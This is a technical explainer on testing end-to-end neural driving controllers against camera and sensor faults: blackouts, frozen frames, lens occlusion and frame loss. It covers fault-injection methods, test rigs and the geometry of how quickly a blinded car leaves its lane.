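# Sensor failure and camera occlusion as stress tests for end-to-end learned driving controllers

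## What is an end-to-end driving controller, and how can its sensors fail?

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor data, into steering commands or a planned path. Engineers train it as a whole, usually on recordings of people driving, instead of writing separate programs for finding the lane or planning a route through traffic. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines the approach as "a direct mapping from sensory data to control commands". The idea goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that could steer a vehicle on public roads. In the mid-2000s, a project called DAVE sent a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley, where it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. A group at the chip maker NVIDIA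 then built DAVE-2, which steered a full-size car in ordinary traffic. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, and researchers still copy its simple design for experiments.

### From image to steering and back

DAVE-2 drives with one forward-facing camera behind the windscreen. Each image passes through a fixed step that normalises the pixel values, then through five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each grid's pattern. The grids are 5 × 5 in the first three layers and 3 × 3 in the last two. Three fully connected layers, in which every value feeds into every unit of the next layer, then reduce the result to a single number.

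That number is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Bojarski's group chose the inverse because the radius of a straight road is infinite, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero. A left turn with a radius of 50 metres is −0.02, and the matching right turn is +0.02.

The car turns its wheels accordingly and moves a little, the camera takes a new image from the new position, and the cycle repeats 30 times a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 46 centimetres between images. NVIDIA confirmed in an online discussion of the system, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, that each steering decision uses only the current frame, so DAVE-2 has no memory of the last good image to fall back on.

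The network also has no output that means "no road here". When Bojarski and colleagues gave it a picture of a forest, its first two convolutional layers produced mostly noise, whereas a picture of an unpaved road had produced a clear outline of the road. The remaining layers still compute a turning radius from the noise.

A modular system divides the work into stages, and engineers can read the output of each one. One example is Autoware Mini, which is based on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software removes the measured points that belong to the ground, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. A planner then adapts a path around the boxes, and a separate controller follows the path. If the car hits a parked van, an engineer can check whether the software drew a box around the van, and so tell a perception error from a planning error.

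DAVE-2 offers no such boundary. Its designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the later ones to steer, but they conceded that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two jobs. NVIDIA had to develop an extra method, which *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) presents, just to find out which parts of an image most influenced the steering. (They included lane markings, road edges and other cars, and also bushes along the verge.)

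Newer controllers are larger, and many have internal detection and prediction parts trained jointly with the planner. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, note that vision-based planners now generally produce waypoints, a short series of future positions, which a simple controller converts into steering, throttle and braking. Each image still affects how the car moves, which in turn affects the next image.

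### Imitation, and what the examples leave out

DAVE-2 acquired its skill through imitation learning: a person demonstrates a task, and a training program adjusts the network until its outputs match the person's actions. By March 2016 NVIDIA had recorded about 72 hours of driving, with each image paired to the driver's steering at that moment. Training minimised the mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

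where ŷᵢ is the network's value of 1/r for image i, yᵢ is the target value and N is the number of images.

A controller with a low L on recorded driving may still drive badly, because its own outputs determine its later inputs. Suppose that it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the situations that a human expert encounters. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number over T steps would be Tε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that the number can grow to as much as T²ε, because one mistake may carry the controller into a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. Ten seconds at 30 images a second gives T = 300. With ε at one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.03 and T²ε is 9. T²ε is a worst case, and it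 counts discrete mistakes, whereas steering errors vary in size, so it describes how errors can accumulate but does not predict what a given car will do.

Bojarski's group wrote that with training data from human driving alone, "the car will slowly drift off the road". To correct for this, they mounted two additional cameras on the recording car, to the left and right of the main one, and used those views as pictures of a car that had strayed from the middle of its lane. They warped the images to simulate more shifts and rotations, and labeled each picture with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it gets into, and the learner is trained again with those examples added to the data.

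Both remedies deal with a car that is in the wrong place but has a clear image of the road, whereas a sensor fault can spoil the image even when the car is in the right place. NVIDIA's recordings covered fog, snow, rain, night and low sun, but the published account does not mention muddy lenses, black frames or stuck frames. Ordinary demonstrations would not supply useful examples of these faults either, because the human driver does not rely on the camera. If mud covers the lens in the middle of a bend, she keeps steering correctly, and the recording pairs an image of mud with steering for a bend that the image does not show. Unless engineers add faulty images on purpose, such images lie outside the training data, and a low training error is no evidence of how the controller will steer in response to them.

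### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Only some tests of a controller include this feedback. In an open-loop test, the network processes a recorded drive and the tester compares its outputs with the recorded steering. If the tester blacks out ten frames, the eleventh still comes from the recording and shows the car safely in its lane, even if the network's outputs during the blackout were bad. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control a real or simulated car, so the eleventh frame shows the view from wherever they have taken it.

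NVIDIA's simulator ran in closed loop on recorded video, computing the car's new position from each steering command and warping the next frame to match. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted one intervention, which was assumed to take six seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave 90 per cent "autonomy".

Open-loop results can be a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Aich and colleagues later tested a wider range of simulated towns and measures, and found an even weaker link between open-loop and closed-loop results than earlier studies had. This is partly because averaging the error over mostly uneventful driving hides the rare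 moments that matter. The error measure also ignores context, so a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right can have the same error even when only one ends in a collision.

The most direct comparison of open-loop and on-road results for corrupted sensor data comes from Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They applied artificial disturbances to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a full-size Volkswagen Passat. For a DAVE-2-style network, open-loop error and on-road failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. None of the five worst disturbance settings in the recordings was among the five worst on the road. This second result probably deserves less weight, because many settings seem to have had only one run each, which makes ties likely, and all the driving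 took place on one 450-metre street. Even so, an open-loop score looks like a poor guide to which faults will make a car leave the road.

### What reaches the network

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a wrong value that results from it, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. If water gets into a camera housing, the water is the fault, the smeared image is the error, and the car's departure from its lane is the failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations of the others.

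The origin of a camera fault matters for repair, but the network receives only pixels, so its behaviour depends on what they contain. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through a camera part by part and divided the effects of failures into "no image" and "altered image". The table below subdivides their two groups and adds timing.

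| What arrives | A possible cause | State of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Dead image processor; electrical overload | Nothing to process |
| Black image (blackout) | Shutter that admits no light | Current but empty |
| Frozen image (freeze) | Stalled processing step | Sharp but increasingly old |
| Partly covered image (lens occlusion) | Mud, ice or tape on the lens | Correct outside the covered patch |
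| Noisy or blurred image | Failed noise reduction; lens out of focus | Complete but degraded |
| Late image | Poor synchronisation; overloaded computer | Sharp but slightly old |
| Wrongly calibrated image | Shifted mount; uncorrected lens distortion | Sharp and current, with the wrong geometry |

In practice, the categories in the table overlap. When no image arrives, the surrounding software may pass on zeros, which produces a blackout, or repeat the last image, which produces a freeze. A gap of only one or a few frames is a frame drop. Frozen and late images are hard to detect because each image looks normal on its own. At 50 km/h, an image that arrives 200 milliseconds late shows the road from a point nearly three metres back.

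The damage differs greatly between classes of failure, at least in systems that perceive but do not steer. *FALCON* (2026) concerns a camera-based network that estimates which parts of the surrounding space hold objects. Its overlap score on a test subset was 28.9. Mild blur cut that to 13.8 and strong blur to 3.5, while a one-degree error in the assumed tilt of all cameras lowered it by 0.1. A steering network may not tolerate a shifted camera as well. DAVE-2's training attached a corrective steering label to every sideways-shifted view, so a camera knocked sideways would presumably make the network steadily apply a correction that the car does not need.

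Other sensors can fail in similar ways. A LiDAR can lose laser power or part of its field of view, or pick up pulses from another car's unit. A stereo pair infers depth by comparing images from two cameras, so a fault in one camera corrupts the estimate. When Ceccarelli and Secci strongly altered the brightness of one camera, both stereo object detectors in their study performed much worse. Some controllers also take the car's speed as a number, and this reading can stick at its last value, just as a camera image can freeze. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024) reviews 108 publications across the range of sensors.

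### Mud on the lens, a van in the way, fog on the road

The word "occlusion" has two meanings in this literature. In lens occlusion, something on the camera blocks part of its view. The blocked patch stays in the same place in the image as the car moves, and hides whatever passes behind it, including the edge of the road. In scene occlusion, the camera works perfectly but one object hides another, as when a parked van hides a pedestrian. This is common in ordinary traffic. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, are fully unobservable at any given moment. Its method keeps a running estimate of where a hidden road user has gone, which requires a camera to have seen that road user earlier, so it does not help if mud has covered the lens since the start of the trip.

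Fog is different because it lies between the camera and the road. A second, clean camera would help if mud covered the first, but it would look through the same fog, and fog scatters laser light too. Human drivers also see less in fog and may slow down, so the right behaviour changes along with the image. Safety standards separate broken sensors, which ISO 26262 covers, from working sensors that cannot see through fog. The latter fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a system that functions as designed. Possenti and colleagues call both "faults", as do many papers on perception, so reported robustness to "sensor faults" may mean robustness to weather.

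### What a stress test measures

A stress test introduces a specified fault and records whether the controller leaves the road, how soon, and in which manoeuvre. The result applies only to that controller on that route. Ceccarelli and Secci fed all-black images to a driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and some runs on straight roads still counted as successes because the car rolled ahead and nothing stood in its way.

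How often the fault occurs on real roads is a separate quantity. The overall risk from sensor faults is roughly

Σ P(fault) × P(crash | fault),

summed over all the kinds of fault, and a stress test can inform only the second factor. The standard engineering method that Ceccarelli and Secci followed would normally rank each failure by its probability and severity together. They left the ranking out, because they had no reference data from which to give credible ratings.

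## How are sensor faults injected in simulation and on vehicles?

Cameras rarely fail on their own at a time that suits an experiment, so researchers use fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a specified fault into a running system and observing what happens. For an end-to-end controller, this usually takes a few lines of code between the camera and the network.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) shows the main loop of Learning by Cheating, an end-to-end agent that drives in CARLA. At each simulation step, the program collects one camera image and the car's speed, passes both to the network with a navigation command such as "turn left", and applies the resulting steering, throttle and braking. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli added two lines of code just before the network to tamper with the image.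 They were studying malicious alterations, but code in the same place can also deliver a black or frozen image. Ceccarelli and Secci used the same agent for their 2,700-run study of camera failures.

### One run, step by step

A test run goes as follows:

1. The injector, a small program, takes each image after the camera has produced it and before the network receives it.
2. If the schedule calls for a fault at that frame, the injector alters the image. Otherwise it leaves the image alone.
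3. It passes the image on with its timestamp, the record of when the camera took it.
4. The test software logs the steering, throttle and brake commands for every frame, along with the car's position and a note of whether the frame was faulty.
5. The researcher repeats the drive without the fault, on the same route, and compares the two logs.

The timestamp on a frozen image can change the test. Suppose the driving software discards any image more than 200 milliseconds old. If the frozen image keeps its original timestamp, the software rejects it once it passes that limit, and the network then receives nothing. If the injector stamps each copy with the current time, the network keeps receiving the stale image for as long as the fault lasts. Real cameras could fail in either way, so researchers should specify which failure a freeze test imitates.

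Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar). It labels every logged frame with the fault's category, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. Researchers can use these labels to compare when the fault began with when the steering changed, and later as ground truth for testing a fault detector.

Ceccarelli and Secci call the fault-free drives "golden runs". They gave the simulator the same random seed each time, so the other cars and the pedestrians always started from the same places. The golden and faulty runs match only until the fault takes effect. If the blinded car brakes late, the car behind it reacts, and the traffic in the two runs then differs. A crash may therefore depend on who happened to be crossing the road, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. A better test uses many routes and seeds and counts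 the drives in which the golden run succeeded and the faulty run failed.

### Formulas for the faults

Let Iₜ be the clean image at frame t and Jₜ the image that the network receives. The fault starts at frame s and lasts for d frames. Outside that interval, Jₜ = Iₜ. Inside it, the formulas are:

| Fault | What the network receives | Settings besides onset and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Jₜ = 0 | None |
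| Freeze | Jₜ = Iₛ₋₁ | None |
| Lens occlusion | Jₜ = m · Iₜ + (1 − m) · D | Mask m, dirt texture D |
| Noise | Jₜ = clip(Iₜ + nₜ), with nₜ drawn from N(0, σ²) | Noise strength σ |
| Delay | Jₜ = Iₜ₋ₖ | Number of frames k |
| Frame drop | Jₜ = Iₜ with probability 1 − p, otherwise Jₜ₋₁ | Loss rate p, clustering of losses |

The occlusion formula multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 where the lens is clear, 0 where the dirt is opaque, and in between where the dirt is translucent. For a road pixel of brightness 180 behind mud of brightness 40, with m = 0.25, the network receives 0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 40 = 75. Neither m nor D has the subscript t, because the dirt does not move. If a program draws a new random mask for every frame, the dirt jumps about, and a controller that combines several frames can fill in the gaps as it could not with real mud.

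The clip function in the noise formula keeps each value between 0 and 255, the usual range for a pixel. Many networks rescale pixels to run from −1 to +1, and if the injector writes the blackout formula's zeros after that step, the image is mid-grey instead of black.

The frame-drop formula repeats the last image when one goes missing. Some driving software instead waits for the next image while the car holds its last command. With a network that has no memory, such as DAVE-2, both methods result in the same steering, because identical images produce identical steering. The results can differ with a controller that compares successive images, because two identical frames are evidence that the car has stopped.

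Experimenters can also delay the controller's commands. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in CARLA in which the car kept its previous command for a set time before the new one took effect. The simulated camera ran at 20 images a second, and the delays were 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds. At the three longer delays, the network also ran only once per delay period, so at 200 milliseconds the car received five commands a second, each of them late. The design mimics a slow computer well, but it does not separate the harm caused by late commands from the harm caused by less frequent ones, and each setting had only 12 runs.

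### Onset, duration, severity, camera and place

A formula describes only what a fault does to the image, but the same blackout can be harmless or disastrous depending on when and where it starts.

A fault triggered at a fixed time can begin at different places on the route in different runs. If the injector blacks out the camera 20 seconds into every run, a slightly faster car may already be in the bend when the fault begins, while a slower one is still on the straight. Triggering the fault at a fixed position on the route avoids this. For a freeze, the onset also determines which image the network keeps receiving. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of robot arms, includes tests with faults from the start of an episode, where the frozen image shows the scene before the arm has done anything. In a car, if the freeze starts on a straight, the network keeps receiving an image of straight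 road all the way through the next bend.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which last until someone repairs the part, from transient ones, which pass, and intermittent ones, which come and go at irregular intervals. A loose connector is a typical intermittent fault. Tests that corrupt every image from start to finish, as Ceccarelli and Secci's did, imitate a permanent fault, so they cannot show whether a car that has drifted for a second would recover once the images returned to normal.

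Tests need to cover a range of fault severities, since a single setting may be one that the controller handles easily or one that no controller could handle. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) plots a CARLA agent's performance as a surface over the intensity and proportion of the corruption. It does this for five kinds of corruption, including noise, glare and masked regions, with separate plots for a stop sign, a right turn and four-lane driving. These surfaces show where performance begins to fall, which is more useful than a pass or fail at one setting.

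If the car has several cameras, the effect of a fault also depends on which camera fails. A dead rear camera may make no difference until the car changes lanes.

These settings multiply quickly. Six faults with three onsets, three durations and four severities make 216 combinations, and ten seeds for each make 2,160 runs, all for one camera on one route. Most studies therefore vary the type of fault and fix nearly everything else. Another approach is to search for the worst cases, and Possenti and colleagues cite DriveFI, a tool that looks for the faults with the greatest effect on safety in industry-grade driving software. This kind of search finds dangerous faults efficiently, but the share of its runs that end in a crash doesn't measure how often faults in general cause crashes, because the tool selects dangerous ones.

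### Frame loss at 30 images a second

The frame-drop formula shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that a camera delivers 30 images a second and that each image has a 20 per cent chance of going missing, independently of the others. A gap of five or more frames starts whenever one image arrives and the next five do not. The probability of this at any given frame is

0.8 × 0.2⁵ = 0.000256,

or once in about 3,900 frames. At 30 frames a second, such a gap starts about once in 130 seconds.

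In practice, frames are often lost in bursts, because a loose plug or an overloaded computer affects many images in a row. If 20 per cent of frames are lost on average and each lost frame is followed by another with probability 0.9, the average burst lasts 10 frames and a new one starts every 50 frames on average. About 66 per cent of bursts (0.9⁴) last at least five frames. At 30 frames per second, a gap of five or more frames therefore starts about every 2.5 seconds, roughly fifty times as often as when the same share of frames is lost independently.

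Longer gaps also do disproportionate damage. Imagine a car at 50 km/h that reaches a bend with a radius of 50 metres just as the images stop, and that carries straight on until the next image arrives. Its sideways distance from the bend is roughly

x = (vt)² / 2r,

where v is the speed, t the time between good images and r the radius. One missing frame leaves 0.067 seconds between images and puts the car about 1 centimetre off. With five missing frames, the figure is 8 centimetres. With thirty, it is about 2 metres, enough to take the car out of its lane. Since the error grows with the square of the gap, thirty single losses spread over a minute do almost nothing, while thirty in a row can end the drive.

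If 20 per cent of frames were lost independently, a gap of thirty frames would practically never occur, but in the bursty stream one starts about every 35 seconds. This calculation is crude because it ignores the steering's response time and any error left over from earlier gaps. Still, a claim that a controller "tolerates 20 per cent frame loss" means little without the gap lengths. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit schedules faults as bursts, defined as unbroken runs of faulty frames, and can reproduce the same schedule in a later test.

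### AVFI

AVFI (Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector) was an early fault injector for complete self-driving agents. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested it in CARLA on a convolutional network trained by imitation, which received images from one forward-facing camera on the car's bonnet. CARLA runs as two programs. A server simulates the town and sends images and measurements such as speed to a client, which drives the car by sending back commands. AVFI injects faults into the messages between the two programs and into the client itself.

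A test campaign begins with a choice of location, for example the camera stream or a particular layer of the network. AVFI then injects one of four classes of fault there:

- Data faults change what the agent measures, including camera images, LiDAR, satellite position and speed. For a camera fault, AVFI intercepts the image from the server, alters it and forwards it to the network.
- Hardware faults flip one or more bits, or hold a bit at a fixed value, in processors, sensors or communication links. AVFI can, for instance, corrupt a steering command on its way back to the server.
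- Timing faults delay data, lose it or deliver it in the wrong order. AVFI can pause the network's output for k frames and then either replay the withheld commands or drop them.
- Machine learning faults add noise to the network's weights.

Only the data faults and some of the timing and hardware faults are sensor faults. Jha's group also counted fog, rain and broken road signs as data faults.

AVFI reports four measures. The mission success rate is the percentage of drives in which the car reaches its destination in the time allowed. Violations per kilometre includes lane violations, driving onto the kerb and collisions, while accidents per kilometre includes only collisions. The time to traffic violation is the time between injecting a fault and the first violation it causes. AVFI includes this last measure because it shows how long a safety system would have to notice the fault and correct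 it.

AVFI's results are preliminary, and the text describes trends without giving rates. Sensor faults lowered mission success and made both it and violations per kilometre more variable across the test scenarios, which suggests that the faults ruined some drives and hardly affected others. Delays between the network's output and the car's response caused a significant rise in violations per kilometre. The longest delay the group discusses is 30 frames, or "a mere 2 s" at the simulator's 15 frames a second. That seems a long delay for driving, since a car at 30 km/h travels nearly 17 metres in two seconds, and a human driver whose steering responded that late would also have collisions. AVFI established that one tool could inject all these faults into a working agent and measure the consequences in traffic, but not how robust the agent was to any particular camera failure.

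The measures have remained useful longer than the results, but they need careful interpretation. A car that stops as soon as its camera fails commits no violations, so it gets a perfect score on violations per kilometre but a poor one on mission success. Averaging per-kilometre rates across drives can also mislead when some drives are short. If one blinded car crashes after 50 metres and another after 2 kilometres, their individual rates are 20 and 0.5 accidents per kilometre, which average 10.25. Yet the two cars together had 2 accidents in 2.05 kilometres, or about 1 per kilometre. The time to a violation exists only for drives that had one, so its average leaves out the cars that drove without any.

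Collision counts can also miss the effects of a fault. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with faults. The system was modular, and they injected the faults into the information that perception passes to control. One type of fault, called linear drift, clearly reduced the smallest distance between the car and its nearest neighbour but did not cause a statistically significant rise in collisions. For a lane-keeping controller, the natural equivalent of this distance is cross-track error, the sideways distance from a reference path.

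### Occluded nuScenes

Some injectors alter recorded data instead of a live stream. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, a version of the nuScenes recordings with artificial faults. The originals come from a car with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. The group kept all the labels and file formats, so a researcher can replace the clean files with the damaged ones and rerun an existing test.

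There are four camera faults, each with its own formula. Dirt comes from three layers of patches, M₀, M₁ and M₂, which the program scales, rotates and positions at random:

J = clip(I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂)).

Here α is an opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The layers are added to the picture, where the simple mask formula replaces part of it. The program also makes the dirt stronger over bright parts of the scene, where it tends to show more. For water, the program first smears the image in one direction and then blends in a layer of droplets O:

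J = (1 − α) · I_smeared + α · O.

The program adds scratches by ordinary blending of the camera image with a picture of a scratched surface. For the fourth fault, soiling, it takes mask shapes from WoodScape, a separate set of images from soiled cameras. It then softens the edges of the mask and blurs the image inside it, which produces a thin haze.

Kumar's group measured how much damage the faults do by comparing clean and altered images on structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three opacities. Water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, scratches by 0.34 and soiling by 0.074. The strongest water setting therefore does about as much damage as the weakest dirt setting, and the first two water settings are nearly the same. Because "level 2" of one fault need not be worse than "level 1" of another, there is good reason to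 measure severity in the image as well as in the program's settings.

For radar, a script can switch off one of the five units, delete up to 99 per cent of the returned points, or shift the points by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres. When it switches off a unit, it chooses which one again for every frame. Kumar's group compare this to a hardware malfunction, but a radar that has failed stays off, and one that is missing for a single frame is easier to work around. For LiDAR, a script can delete a random share of the points, all those on one side of the car, or those inside a wedge. For a forward wedge of angle α, it deletes points with x > 0 and |θ| ≤ α/2, where x is the distance ahead and θ is the direction of the point. Wedges of 30, 60 and 90 degrees are typical.

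Three perception models all did worse on the altered data. SimpleBEV's overlap score for finding vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3, BEVCar's score for mapping the surroundings fell from 70.9 to 60.1, and BEVFusion's object-detection score fell from 56.6 to 48.6. The tasks and scores differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. None of the three drives a car, and Occluded nuScenes supports only open-loop tests. The formulas would work just as well in a closed-loop injector if the dirt stayed in one place.

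### Small cars as test rigs

A closed-loop test on hardware needs a car that can crash cheaply. Three open designs illustrate the options.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) corrupted camera images in software while a real car and a simulated copy were driving. The real car was a Donkeycar, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car with a camera and software for training steering networks. It drove on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and the simulator reproduced the car, track and room. Both cameras delivered 21 images a second, so the car moved 6.7 centimetres between images at its top speed of 1.4 metres a second. The tests used 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Running every combination for one lap with each of three networks, in both environments, took 570 runs.

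Stocco and colleagues scored each lap from 0 to 15. A car that stays on the road scores 0, one that leaves the road and returns scores 2 to 6, and one that leaves for good scores 11 to 15, with higher scores for failures earlier in the lap. The score therefore also depends on the track's layout, since equally bad cars will tend to score higher on tracks where the first difficult bend comes early.

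The simulator outputs the car's cross-track error directly, but the real Donkeycar has no instrument for measuring it, so the group trained a second network to estimate it from the camera image. They trained it on simulated images with known positions, which another network had converted to look like photographs of the real track. The estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average. Injecting faults in software lets the measuring network receive the clean image while the driving network receives the corrupted one, whereas tape on the lens would block the view for both.

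Roboracer is larger and much faster. *F1/10* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a 1:10-scale racing car with a chassis that can reach 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), and it was long called F1TENTH (*Advancing Autonomous Racing*, 2025). The standard car carries a webcam, a depth camera, a LiDAR and an inertial sensor, so it suits tests in which one sensor fails and another keeps working. *Depth Matters* (2025), for example, used it for an end-to-end controller that takes both colour and depth images. The software runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. This makes injection simple, because a new node can receive each camera image, alter it and publish it on a second channel, which the driving network reads instead. Sensor readings have to be matched in time even without faults. O'Kelly and colleagues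 collected images at 30 a second and steering readings at 50, so they needed an extra node to match the two.

The third rig is a miniature car with Ackermann steering, the arrangement in ordinary cars, where the inner front wheel turns more sharply than the outer one. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, drove it on a printed road mat of 3.2 by 2.8 metres and built a copy in the Webots simulator. The car sends its images by radio to a desktop computer, which runs the network ten times a second and sends commands back. The group injected no faults, but their measurements are the kind that a fault study needs first. For each position p of the car, they computed the cross-track error as the distance to the nearest point on the ideal route:

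e = min ‖p − q‖, over all points q on the route.

In three runs, the network's mean error was 6.1 ± 1.2 centimetres, compared with 4.7 for human drivers. Three runs would be too few to detect a half-centimetre change in mean error caused by a fault.

### Tape on the lens, or software behind it

On any of these cars, an experimenter can block the lens with tape or dirt, or inject the fault in software between the camera and the network. Software faults are far easier to repeat. A program can apply the same mask at the same place on every lap, and it can also produce freezes, delays and dropped frames, which tape cannot. Tape can shift and mud dries, and both are there from the start of the run. Blocking the lens partway through a run requires a flap that closes on command. Even with software faults, a physical car does not drive exactly the same way on every run. Stocco and colleagues recharged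 their Donkeycar whenever the battery fell below 11.8 volts, because lower voltages affected the driving.

Tape and dirt on the lens are more realistic than a mask added in software, because the light passes through the whole camera. Something stuck to a lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a soft shadow, whereas a carelessly drawn mask has sharp edges. A camera with automatic exposure may also brighten the rest of the picture in response to a dark patch, which a mask applied afterwards doesn't reproduce. Some effects are hard to add in software. Ceccarelli and Secci left lens flare out of their driving tests because it depends on the position of the sun and the movement of the car. In a simulator, even the clean images are artificial. One compromise is to photograph a plain white card through the dirty lens, derive a mask from the photograph and apply it in software in later tests.

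A software injector on a real car also adds delay, unlike tape. A simulator can avoid this problem by pausing its clock until the program finishes. On the miniature Ackermann car, Couto and colleagues measured a median delay of 59.5 milliseconds between taking an image and moving the wheels, with 5 per cent of delays longer than 118.7 milliseconds. An injector that added 20 milliseconds would lengthen the typical delay by a third. In that time, the car would travel 3 millimetres at its test speed of 0.15 metres a second, while a roboracer at full speed would travel 36 centimetres. Researchers can give both sets of runs the same delay by leaving the injector on during the golden runs and passing images through unaltered. The same concern applies to live injection on a full-size car, as done by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

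A physical test also needs a way to stop the car that does not depend on the system under test. The miniature car has a watchdog, a timer on its circuit board that acts if no command arrives for 500 milliseconds. It guards against a broken radio link or a crashed program, but it would not react to a blackout, because a network that receives black images still sends ten commands a second. In a blackout, a person has to stop the car with a separate switch. The switch should not share a radio link or a computer with the camera, because one failure could then disable both. The switch is less effective at high speed. If the operator takes one second to react, the miniature car travels 15 centimetres, but a roboracer at top speed travels 18 metres, more than the length of most laboratories.

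## Why does a controller leave the road when its camera is blocked?

A controller with a blocked camera keeps sending steering commands, but they no longer depend on where the road is. Normally, each new image shows any drift, and the network steers back. When the image goes black or freezes, it no longer shows the drift, so the network can't correct its steering errors and the car drifts further as it drives.

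### What the network computes from a black or frozen image

DAVE-2 is the simplest case because it steers from one image at a time. In a blackout, every pixel is zero and every patch of the image is identical. Each grid of weights in the first layer therefore produces the same number at every position, and so do the grids in the layers after it. The fully connected layers turn these numbers into a single output,

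c = f(0),

where f is the trained network and 0 stands for the all-black image. The weights alone determine c. The car follows a circle of radius 1/|c|, or a straight line if c happens to be zero, whether the road bends left, bends right or stops at a junction.

Ordinary training does nothing to make c, the network's output for a black image, a sensible value, because no black image contributes to the training error. The value may not be near zero, even though most driving is nearly straight, because Bojarski and colleagues gave bends a larger share of their training data to remove a bias towards driving straight. They did not report what their network does with a black image, but anyone who has the network can find out by running it on one. With a real covered lens, sensor noise would make the output flicker around c.

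Some controllers take inputs besides the image. When the image is black, the Learning by Cheating agent's planned path can still vary with the car's speed and the navigation command, but the path cannot follow the road.

When the image freezes, the network repeats its last steering command. This is often a better guess than c, because a road that is bending usually still bends a moment later. But the last command may also include a correction. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 20 centimetres left of the lane centre, and the network steers it back over two seconds, the period used in DAVE-2's training labels. A symmetric S-shaped path needs a curvature of about 0.001 per metre to the right for one second, then the same to the left for one second. If the image freezes at the start, the steering stays to the right. On a straight road, the car crosses the lane centre and is 75 centimetres to the right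 of it after about three seconds.

### How far the car gets

A simple model of a car's motion, the kinematic bicycle model, gives the distance in general. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it ignores tyre slip. In the notation of *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), slightly simplified, the equations are

ẋ = v cos ψ, ẏ = v sin ψ, ψ̇ = (v/L) tan δ.

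Here x and y are the car's position, v is its speed, ψ is its heading, L is the distance between the axles and δ is the angle of the front wheel. A dot means the rate of change over time. Dividing the third equation by v gives the change in heading per metre travelled, tan δ / L. This is the curvature of the car's path, which DAVE-2 outputs as 1/r.

Let the car start in the middle of its lane, pointing along it, and let its curvature κ_c and the road's curvature κ_r stay constant once the fault begins. After s metres, the car's heading has changed by κ_c·s and the road's by κ_r·s. The angle between them is Δκ·s, where Δκ = |κ_r − κ_c| is the curvature mismatch. For small angles, the car moves sideways by that angle for every metre forward, so the sideways error e grows at the rate de/ds = Δκ·s. Adding this up from 0 to s gives

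e = ½ Δκ s².

If the car has a sideways margin m, it leaves its lane after

s = √(2m / Δκ).

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.3 metres wide has 0.75 metres to spare on each side. If its wheels stay straight when it reaches a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the mismatch is 1/50 = 0.02, and the car reaches the edge of the lane after s = √(2 × 0.75 / 0.02) = √75, or 8.7 metres. In this model the distance is the same at any speed, but the car covers it in 1.6 seconds at 20 km/h and 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Even with full braking, the car needs more than 8.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

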